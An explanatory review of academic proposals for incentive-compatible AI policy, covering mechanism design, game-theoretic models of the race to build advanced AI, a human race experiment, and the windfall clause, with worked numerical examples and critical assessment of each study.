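# Incentive-Compatible AI Policy: What Academic Work Has Proposed, How Well It Is Tested, and Why Researchers Hesitate to Advocate It

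## What makes an AI policy incentive-compatible

An AI policy is incentive-compatible if acting safely and reporting truthfully best serve the interests of the companies and states that build AI. Whether a company obeys a plain order to test a model before release depends on how closely officials watch it or how much its managers care. An incentive-compatible rule uses a fine, subsidy, licence or insurance premium to make testing the most profitable choice, so that even a company interested only in profit would run the test. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the concept of incentive compatibility in 1972, and economists have since applied it to auctions, taxation and pollution control.

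### Why a developer's interest differs from the public's

Most of the proposals for AI concern developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models, and above all frontier developers, which build the most capable ones. These companies bear only part of the harm they risk. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the loss, though they had no say in how carefully the developer tested the model. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who chose the action. Left alone, a company weighs its own share of the harm against the cost of preventing it, so when that share is small, it will spend less on prevention than the public would want.

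The gap can arise even in an ordinary supply chain. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider of a large language model that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer chatbot. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation, but Tsoy assumes that the provider does not. The provider therefore gains from a safer model only through the access fee it can negotiate. Because it shares the gain with the agencies, it may invest less in safety than would maximise either the industry's profit or the welfare of the whole market. Together, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because smaller accident losses help each of them win business from the others. Whether competition erodes safety therefore depends on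 who competes and who bears the losses from accidents. Tsoy limits the result to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophes. In a catastrophe, the provider would probably bear an even smaller share of the harm, since a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

Companies also benefit from being first. If the first company to reach a new capability wins most of the customers and investors, a company can expect to lose some of them with every extra month of testing, while the public may lose little by waiting.

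A developer knows more about its models than any regulator does. It has the training data, its internal test results and the engineers who remember what went wrong. Officials have to rely on audits, disclosures and outside evaluations, as Tshilidzi Marwala points out in the United Nations University's *Cutting the Cake of AI Governance* (2026). If they cannot tell which models are unsafe, the power to fine developers for selling unsafe models is of little use to them.

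### Equilibrium and mechanism design

What one developer gains by cutting corners often depends on what the others do, so the analysis needs a concept of where self-interested choices will settle. The standard one is the Nash equilibrium, introduced in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950). It is a set of choices, one for each actor, from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. For example, everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium because no driver gains by switching to the left alone.

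Driving on the left is incentive-compatible where everybody else does it, and this example shows a known weakness of the concept. The same rules can have several equilibria, and people may end up in a bad one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), by the prize committee for that year's economics Nobel, discusses this danger. An agreement under which each developer tests thoroughly as long as the others do might work as its drafters hoped, or it might lead to no developer testing because none expects the others to.

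Game theory usually takes the rules as given and predicts what people will do. Mechanism design instead starts from a desired outcome and works out rules that lead self-interested actors to it. In Hurwicz's formulation, a mechanism is a system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns those messages into an outcome. For AI, the message could be a developer's safety report, and the outcome could be permission to release the model, a subsidy or a fine.

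Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 prize with Hurwicz and Eric Maskin, divides the designer's problem into honesty and obedience. In his prize lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), he imagines a trusted mediator who asks everyone for their private information and then recommends an action to each. People may lie to the mediator (adverse selection) or ignore the recommendation when nobody can see what they do (moral hazard). A plan is incentive-compatible if honesty and obedience together form an equilibrium. An AI developer could hide a worrying test result, or it could report everything correctly and then neglect the safeguards it promised.

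### The two conditions

Every proposal has to meet two conditions. Complying must be at least as good for the company as cheating, which economists call an incentive constraint, and joining the scheme must be at least as good as staying outside it, which they call a participation constraint. Both are easy to write down for a simple fine.

Let R be what a developer earns by releasing a model and c the cost of testing it properly. Let d be the part of the expected harm from an untested model that the developer itself would bear, F the fine for skipping the test, and O what the developer could earn outside the scheme, perhaps by moving to another country. Complying beats cheating if

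R − c ≥ R − d − F, which simplifies to F ≥ c − d,

and joining beats staying out if

R − c ≥ O.

This example uses invented figures, in millions of dollars. The developer earns 50 from the model and could earn 30 elsewhere. The test costs 10. Skipping it causes an expected harm of 20, of which 4 falls on the developer through lost customers and 16 on other people. The public would want the test, since it costs 10 and prevents an expected harm of 20. The developer skips it, since that saves 10 and loses only 4. By the first inequality, the fine has to be at least 6 to change that.

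| Rule | Test and release | Skip the test | Stay out | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40 | 46 | 30 | Skips the test |
| Fine of 5 | 40 | 41 | 30 | Skips the test and pays |
| Fine of 8 | 40 | 38 | 30 | Tests |
| Costlier test (25), fine of 30 | 25 | 16 | 30 | Leaves |

The fine of 5 raises money but does not improve safety. The fine of 8 works only if inspectors catch every violation and the developer can pay. If inspectors catch only some violations, the fine has to be larger. In the last row, cheating is a terrible choice, but the rule still fails because the developer does better by leaving. Raising the fine further would not help, because it would make cheating worse without changing how complying compares with leaving.

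Tsoy finds the same trade-off in his model of the supply chain. A legal minimum level of safety raises investment in safety, but a strict one cuts profits and may drive the provider out of the market. Marwala worries about companies moving their development to places with less oversight, which corresponds to a high O. The second condition therefore matters more when a company can easily avoid the rule. If a statute covered every large market, a developer would gain little by staying out, but a developer will sign a voluntary pledge only if it expects to be better off for signing.

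The two conditions can also conflict. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that, in a standard model of an exchange economy, no mechanism can secure truthful reporting and voluntary participation and still make every change that would benefit someone and harm nobody. The problem is worse for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid. A survey by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a mechanism that funds public goods efficiently, but only if participation is compulsory. It also cites George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite's result that, if everyone must agree before a project starts, the chance of funding it falls towards zero as the group grows, even in a case where everybody knows that all could be better off with it. The survey suggests that this may be why English villages drained their marshes and enclosed their fields much earlier than French villages, where such projects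 required unanimity. Restraint in AI development resembles a public good, because each company and each country benefits from the caution of the others. This is a reason to expect trouble for any scheme that needs the consent of every developer or every government before it begins.

### Private information and safety tests

In the example of the fine, the regulator could see whether the developer had run the test, but it is much harder to see whether the model is safe. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) describes two gaps in what the regulator knows. Providers keep their data, model weights and training procedures secret, often with the protection of trade-secret law, so the regulator has to judge a model by its behaviour. It also sees that behaviour only on a limited sample of test cases, so a model that fails on one sample might pass on another. A company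 that knows its model is substandard can submit it anyway and hope to pass by luck.

Singh and colleagues want a scheme in which substandard providers choose to stay out of the market. Each provider pays a fee to enter and receives a licence whose value depends on how its model performs in the tests. For a provider that falls short of the requirement, the expected value of every licence on offer must be no greater than the fee, while for a provider that meets it, at least one licence must have an expected value greater than the fee. The participation constraint should therefore hold for safe providers and fail for unsafe ones. The scheme relies on each provider's knowledge of how likely its model is to do well in the tests, which no one else has.

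By the revelation principle, a designer can limit the search to schemes that make honesty and obedience people's best choice. Any result that self-interested people would reach in equilibrium under any set of rules, even by lying and disobeying, can also come about under a scheme of this kind. Myerson proves this by having the trusted mediator work out how each person would have lied and disobeyed, and then recommend the resulting actions, so that nobody gains by deceiving the mediator. A designer who finds that no truthful scheme reaches a goal can therefore conclude that no other scheme will reach it either.

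Inducing people to be truthful can mean losing some sales that would benefit both sides, however, as Myerson shows with an example. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets a price halfway between them. A seller who values the object at $0 expects a profit of $30 if he admits it and $45 if he claims $80, so he lies. Myerson's revised plan lowers the price from $90 to $80 when the seller reports $80 and the buyer reports $100, and raises it from $10 to $20 when the seller reports $0 and the buyer reports $20. In both cases, the sale goes through only five times in six. A seller who values the object at $0 now expects $33.33 whether he lies or tells the truth, but one time in twelve,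 a sale that would have benefited both people does not happen.

Pollution regulators face a similar problem, because a company may well know its clean-up costs when the regulator does not. According to the Nobel Prize's *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel*, a regulator has to restrict companies that claim high clean-up costs to a low level of activity, or every company will claim them. The same presumably applies to AI. If a regulator excuses developers that say a safety test is too expensive, every developer will soon say so, unless the excuse comes with a drawback such as a smaller release.

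Marwala proposes a simpler way to get honest disclosure, modelled on sharing a cake, where one person cuts fairly because the other chooses first. In his version, the developer discloses its model's risks and suggests how to test it, and the regulator then picks the strictest test or limit. The analogy seems weaker than he makes it, because the person choosing can see both slices, while a regulator cannot see a risk that the developer has left out. A developer that knew of a dangerous flaw could suggest only tests that miss it, so even the strictest would not find it. The regulator would need its own tests and some idea of which risks to test for.

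### Norms and resentment

All these calculations treat what a company and its staff want as fixed before a rule is introduced. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, doubts that these wants are fixed. He distinguishes extrinsic measures, which use constraints or incentives to get AI researchers to pursue beneficial designs even if they do not want to, from intrinsic measures, which lead them to want to. Fines and subsidies are extrinsic. Intrinsic measures include building social norms among researchers, choosing messengers they respect, presenting safety in ways that appeal to them, and stigmatizing harmful work.

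Baum mainly argues that people's reactions to extrinsic measures can decide whether those measures succeed. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs generally work, even though the authorities rarely enforce them, because most people agree with them. Some believe a ban on flag burning would lead more people to burn flags in protest. If AI researchers resented a rule in the same way, it could fail or even backfire. It might not take much resentment. With the figures above, if resentful engineers worked so grudgingly that a proper test cost 13 instead of 10, the fine would have to be at least 9, and the fine of 8 would no longer work.

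Baum took his examples from outside AI because, he says, there had been little research on how to promote beneficial AI. The flag-burning example rests only on a common belief. Baum shows that resentment can defeat an incentive, but not how often this happens or whether the managers who set a company's safety budget react as its researchers do.

### Whose incentives

Baum wrote about researchers, but the proposals mostly address organisations, especially developers. Governments make the rules but also have their own interests, since a state that hosts a leading developer may gain from a lax rule. Some schemes add private auditors or regulators, who could earn more by passing a paying client than by failing it, and others add insurers, who profit if they price risk well. Each of these parties needs its own incentive to do its job properly.

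The incentives of AI systems themselves are a different question. *Economics and AI Risk* (Siegmann, 2023), a research agenda for economists, also separates the design of policies from the design of AI systems that reliably do what people want. Researchers have recently applied mechanism design to AI systems as well. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies how to reward an AI agent for honesty and obedience when nobody knows what the agent prefers or what it can do.

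## Models of the race to build advanced AI first

In the previous section's example of the fine, one developer decided alone. When several developers want to be first, how cautious each can be without falling behind depends on how cautious its rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this situation, and other researchers have since extended the model. The paper first appeared as a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, then in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

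### Capability, safety and enmity

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability x, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's AI comes into use, so the losers' precautions do not make it any safer.

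A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. Another team's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams in this model cut corners even though a disaster hurts the team that causes it as much as anyone else, whereas the developer in the earlier example bore only a fifth of the harm.

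Capability and safety are on the same scale, so a team with a capability lead of 1 could take every precaution and still tie with a rival that took none.

### The equilibrium when everyone knows who is ahead

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can either overtake it or let it win.

To overtake, the runner-up needs the higher score, so its own safety has to be slightly below s − Δ. It then wins, succeeds with that probability and expects a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the runner-up expects s(1 − e). It stays behind if

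s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity, or s = 1 if Δ is larger than e. The risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e, or zero if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

In this equilibrium the runner-up's safety is s − Δ, which brings its score level with the leader's. If ties go to the leader, the leader still wins, but any further precaution would make it lose. There are also less safe equilibria, because the runner-up loses either way and can lower its safety further without being worse off. The leader then has to lower its own safety to keep winning. The value Δ/e comes from the safest of these equilibria.

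The formula gives these risks of disaster:

| Leader's lead (Δ) | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

With a lead of 0.25, the modeled race carries no risk of disaster when enmity between the rivals is low and a 75% risk when it is high. Enmity makes losing worse, so the team that is behind accepts more danger to avoid it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. A promise to share the winner's profits, which the next section covers, would also make losing less bad.

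### More teams and more information

Calculating the effect of having more teams, or of teams knowing less, requires averaging over all the capabilities that teams might be randomly assigned. Armstrong and colleagues do this for three cases. The figures below come from their formulas, with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability µ of 2.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
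|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the first row, every team is in the same position and chooses the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cost is a slightly higher risk of disaster, which matters only if the team would have won anyway, and with n teams that happens one time in n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

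s = µ/(en), again with a maximum of 1.

Extra teams lower safety because each one is less likely to win, and a team that will probably lose gives up little by being reckless. When everyone's capability is public, extra teams also tend to narrow the gap between the best team and the second best, which leaves the leader less room to take precautions without being overtaken.

More teams can also reduce the risk. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two. For a µ of 10 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Both figures are small because, when µ is large, capability decides the race and cutting corners gains a team little.

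The effect of the number of teams also depends on what else changes with it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. They conclude that mergers, limits on resources and ways for firms to commit themselves can sometimes improve welfare.

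The most surprising result of the 2013 model is that giving teams more knowledge can increase the risk. The teams know more with each step down the two-team column, and the risk rises from 0% to 42%. A strong team that knows only its own strength can be careful, so serious danger arises only when all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take fewer precautions if they are evenly matched. Private knowledge is still worse than public knowledge in some cases. With two teams and both e and µ at 0.5, the risk is 78% if capabilities are private and 67% if they are public.

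Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the case where nobody knows anything, because they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers that publish test scores with each new model are presumably now closer to the case where capabilities are public.

The harmful information in the model is how capable each team is, whereas a regulator mostly wants to know how safe each team's product is. A rule that made developers report failed safety tests would do the same harm only if the reports also showed rivals how capable each developer was.

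### When luck matters

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck and find that it can reverse the comparison between public and private information. They consider two states racing for a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

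exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The number m measures how much the states' scores, rather than luck, determine who wins the race. A state whose score is 0.25 higher wins 62% of the time if m is 2 and 92% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety approaches the value given by the earlier formula, Δ/e. For any positive m, the game with public capabilities has only one equilibrium in which neither state randomises, so adding a little luck removes the worse equilibria described above.

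Public information leads states to compete less when it reveals a wide gap between them and harder when it reveals that they are close. In the main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, the second effect is stronger only if the race's decisiveness, m, is above 6. In less decisive races, public information is safer than private information because even close rivals gain little by cutting corners.

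Emery-Xu and colleagues draw policy advice from this in their August 2023 manuscript. They expect races to be less decisive in early research and in new fields, where openness would help, and more decisive near the end, where secrecy would be safer. They also warn that hype can increase the danger, because a state that believes progress is fast and certain will expect to gain more from cutting corners. The advice is hard to apply to AI because nobody has measured m for the AI race, and developers may disagree about how near the end they are.

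The historical evidence for the model is thin. It consists of one case for each combination of a small or large gap with public or private information. The missile race of the 1950s is the case of a large gap with private information. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The space race is the case of a small gap with public information, in which the launch of Sputnik led President Eisenhower to give the American satellite programme priority again. These cases show governments speeding up after they learned, or thought they had learned, where a rival stood. They provide much less evidence on whether anyone dropped precautions, which is what the model predicts.

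In one extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count towards the overall risk. This seems closer to AI than the basic model, because frontier developers all release their AI systems. With this change, both states take fewer precautions. A state's own care protects it less, because part of the danger comes from its rival, and each is tempted to leave the effort to the other.

A larger lead may not always make a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Stafford and co-authors in which a wider gap raises the risk if enmity is high and lowers it if enmity is low. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) also models races between states. In its model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

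### Where regulation helps and where it hinders

These models assume that teams calculate their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory to study which habits spread when developers copy whoever is doing well. In its race, a safe team needs W rounds of work to reach the goal. An unsafe team saves a cost c in each round and works s times as fast (s now stands for speed, not safety). Rivals share a modest benefit b in each round, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize B.

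An unsafe team may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. The probability of a setback is p for a team that never takes precautions and falls in proportion to how often a team takes them. In each round, an unsafe team may also be found out and earn nothing for that round. Each team is either always safe, always unsafe, or starts safe and then copies its rival's last move.

When the goal is near, the prize matters far more than b or c, and the race comes down to a few numbers. Let 1 be what each of two safe teams earns per round, which is half the prize divided by the number of rounds. Two unsafe teams finish s times sooner, so each earns s(1 − p) on average. An unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 2s(1 − p), while the safe team gets almost nothing. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the payoffs are as follows:

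| Risk of a setback (p) | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0 |

When the risk is 60%, a team earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but both teams would earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe, so a rule requiring safety would help them. At 20%, both earn more when both are unsafe, and the same rule would cost them money. At 90%, if both teams are safe, neither gains by switching, and safe behavior spreads without a rule.

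There is a general formula for each boundary. Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if 1 > s(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/s.

Copying favours safety if a safe team does better than an unsafe one against a rival that is equally likely to be either. That requires 1 + 0 > 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

At a speed of 1.5, regulation helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%. The upper boundary rises with more teams, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team that wins. With enough teams, safety does not spread by itself at any level of risk.

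If the goal is far off, beyond about 10,000 rounds in the main example, the benefits earned along the way matter more than the prize, and safe habits usually win. At some low levels of risk, teams would earn more by working unsafely, but the chance of exposure keeps them careful. Han and colleagues conclude that less monitoring would raise social welfare in those cases.

That conclusion depends on measuring welfare as the average payoff of the racing teams. In some versions of the model, a setback also hurts the other racers, but people outside the race never lose anything. Including them could change the answer in the first row of the table. With a 20% risk, each team gains 0.2 when both are unsafe. If each setback also harmed outsiders by more than 1, about what a safe team earns, the expected harm would exceed the gain. For a technology that might cause a catastrophe, the zone in which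 regulation hinders could be very small or empty. A regulator would also have to know the speed advantage and the risk to tell which zone it was in. Later versions of the model add rewards and sanctions, which come up in the section on subsidies.

### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people made choices in a race, which none of the work above observed. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them 1 step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a £2 prize, and players who tied shared it.

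A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions. They expected players to be safer with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and they expected each player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and the gambles predicted nothing. (These figures and the regressions cover 338 participants and leave out the first round.)

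The 10% group was added later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is just large enough to be statistically significant, but it disappears when the regressions control for background and risk preferences. The groups also took part at different times and differed in other ways. For example, about 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

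Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to match their rivals. In a regression without interactions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This could be partly because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. The preregistered type of regression allows for such differences between pairs. Its estimate is less than half as large as the one in the comparable main regression, and it narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057).

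The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the simplest regression that includes race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Being behind made players more likely to choose Unsafe, by a statistically significant amount, in only one of the main regressions, and only in pairs where both players had just chosen Safe. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was the opposite. The rules could also produce this pattern even if players did not fear losing, because only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback. A player who expected to lose could therefore choose Unsafe at no risk.

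The experiment gives some reason to think that people in a race respond to what a rival does, which fits the strategy of copying the rival in Han's model. If companies behave the same way, developers could copy each other's visible shortcuts or visible restraint. But the players were individuals who spent about 20 minutes on the task for a bonus of at most £5. They had no customers, boards or regulators, and their Unsafe choices put nobody else at risk of a setback. The groups at 60% and 90% both faced a heavy loss, so their similar results do not show that companies would ignore larger penalties. Because every player had a rival and the same prize to win, the experiment also cannot show that competition itself made anyone less safe. Testing that would require a comparison group doing the same task without a rival.

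## The windfall clause: promising profits in advance

Companies in the race model cut corners because losing is so much worse for them than winning. They could narrow that gap by promising, before anyone has won, to give away part of the prize. According to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested such a promise. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked it out in detail in *The Windfall Clause*. A company that signs commits to donating a rising share of its profits if they ever reach an unprecedented size. O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread the wealth from AI and to support people who lose their jobs to it. A year later, other researchers asked whether the clause could also make the race safer.

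### How much a company would pay

The payment depends on the company's yearly profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O’Keefe and colleagues offer this schedule as an illustration:

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
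| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its band. Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD expects world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit. A company earning a tenth of world output would give away 18% of its profit, and every company would give away less than half.

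Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output. Saudi Aramco was the only company in the second band, and O'Keefe and colleagues found none in history that would have reached the third. The 1% band exists so that a company makes small payments for some years before it owes large ones. Recipients get practice spending the money, and the company would find it harder to claim later that it never meant to be bound.

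### Why a company might sign

Signing is voluntary, so the clause has to meet the participation constraint. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a signatory to gain goodwill among customers and to attract researchers who care what their work is for. They cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one, although the two groups may differ in other ways too. They also expect governments to be less eager to tax or seize a company that has already promised to share. A Belgian mining company worried about such government action in 1946, after making huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb. It offered the colonial government of the Congo a large cheque for social welfare, but the governor declined it to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

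The promise has a low expected cost as long as a windfall is unlikely and far away. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company with a 1% chance, in 2019, of earning $5 trillion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the expected cost of its promise at $649 million. (They multiply by 0.9 for each year of waiting; the more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion.) For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave $414 million in cash in that year alone, measured in the same dollars.

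The cost rises steeply as the windfall comes closer, so the companies most likely to owe money would have the most reason to refuse. For a company with a 10% chance of earning such profits starting in ten years, the same formula gives a cost of $170 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore call the project time-sensitive, and note that a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon.

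### What would make the promise binding

Directors of an American company have to act in its interest, which limits how much they can give away. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, courts require donations to be reasonable, and use as a guide the tax rule that lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. A windfall payment could exceed that, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year the company was valued at $100 million. He later made over $5.3 billion from them before tax, but that does not show that the grant was excessive when Facebook made it.

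A promise to make a gift is not usually enforceable if the giver gets nothing in return. The recipient could turn the promise into an ordinary contract by taking on duties, such as running the charitable programmes and publicising the company's role. American courts may also enforce a promise because somebody relied on it, and they are more willing to do this for pledges to charity. California and New York require evidence that someone acted on the pledge, and setting up a fund to receive the money should be enough.

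A shareholder might still ask a court to stop the payment years later. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the court to refuse, because stopping it would take away an innocent recipient's contractual rights. They admit that courts could depart from precedent on such a novel contract.

### The clause in the race model

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add the clause to the 2013 race model. The winner gives a share τ of the prize to good causes. Donation enmity, g, measures how much the companies dislike those causes. If g is 0, a company values the donation as much as its own profit, and if g is 1, it finds the donation as bad as a disaster.

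If the winner's AI works as intended, the winner gets 1 − τg, and a loser gets

(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − g),

where e is the enmity between companies. Both benefit equally from the donation, so the gap between winning and losing shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e. What drives the race is this gap relative to the value of winning, so the clause works as if it had reduced enmity to

e(1 − τ) / (1 − τg).

The leader's safety is its lead divided by this smaller number, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the results for a lead of 0.25, an enmity of 0.5 and a g of 0.4. With these numbers, a company values its own success at 1, the donation of a whole prize at 0.6 and a rival's success at 0.5.

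| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 47% | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 62.5% | 0.25 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader gains from pledging more than half of its winnings because the pledge makes it much more likely to have any winnings. Raising the pledge above 62.5% only costs the leader money, since the risk is already zero.

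A small pledge reduces the risk very little. Under the illustrative schedule, a company earning 2% of world output would give away about 10% of its profit, which lowers the risk from 50% to 47%. Even the largest companies would stay below the 50% row. A clause meant to prevent a dangerous race would need far higher rates than those O'Keefe and colleagues sketched for sharing wealth.

### When companies would agree to it

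Bova and colleagues first suppose that companies decide before they know who is ahead. If they pledge the entire prize, nobody gains by winning, so they all take full precautions and each gets 1 − g. Without a clause, two companies with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2 can expect about 0.58 each, so they would sign if g is below about 0.42. With five companies, the expected payoff without a clause falls to 0.33, and they would sign for any g up to 0.67, even if they liked the donation less than a rival's success. In general, the more dangerous the race, the more causes a company would accept to end it.

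Companies may also decide after learning who is ahead. A leader that could afford every precaution anyway will refuse, because a clause would take its money without making it any safer. A leader with a smaller lead will find some clause better than none if

g ≤ 1 / (1 + s),

where s is its safety without a clause. Since s is at most 1, a g of 0.5 or less is always low enough.

From this, Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would have no reason to abandon an early clause once they learned each other's strength. Their formulas do not support this when the pledge is the entire prize. With two companies and a g of 0.4, the leader gets 0.6 under the clause but would get more without it whenever its lead exceeds 0.3. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, that happens in 72% of races. In most of these, the leader would be fully safe on its own, so abandoning the clause would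 make the charities and the runner-up worse off without making a disaster more likely. In the rest, which make up 16% of all races, abandoning it would bring back some risk of disaster. The leader might still accept a smaller pledge.

### What the result depends on

In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed. This prevents free-riding, since no company can stay out and still benefit from the safety that others' pledges provide, but it also lets a single holdout block the scheme. The holdout could be a government laboratory with no profits to pledge.

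The model also leaves out investors. A company that had promised away its entire windfall might struggle to raise money, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that investors would prefer rivals that had not signed. They suggest paying the recipients in shares instead of cash, so the company could offer new investors shares with a stronger claim on the profits than the recipients have. This would make raising money easier, but any profits those investors took would no longer be shared, and the company would again have more to win.

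Nobody has measured g, and it probably differs between companies. It depends on who would spend the money and on what. Enmity may also have little to do with money. Bova and colleagues assume that the prize can be divided, whether it is profit, market share or economic power. If a company wants to win because it fears what a rival would do with the technology, a donation from that rival will not reassure it much. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause shares the profits from advanced AI but leaves control of it in private hands.

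### Escaping the promise

A signatory could try to move its profits to a subsidiary or parent company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would require the parent to sign and would count the whole group's profits. Paying the profits out as dividends first would be illegal, because a company can pay dividends only from what is left after its debts, which would include the windfall payment.

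Selling the AI to a company not bound by the clause is a harder case. The price would count as profit, so the seller would owe a share of it and should refuse any price below the AI's full value. But this assumes that the price falls in the same band as the later profits would. A company that sold early, while a windfall was still unlikely, might receive less than 1% of world output and so owe at most 1% of the price.

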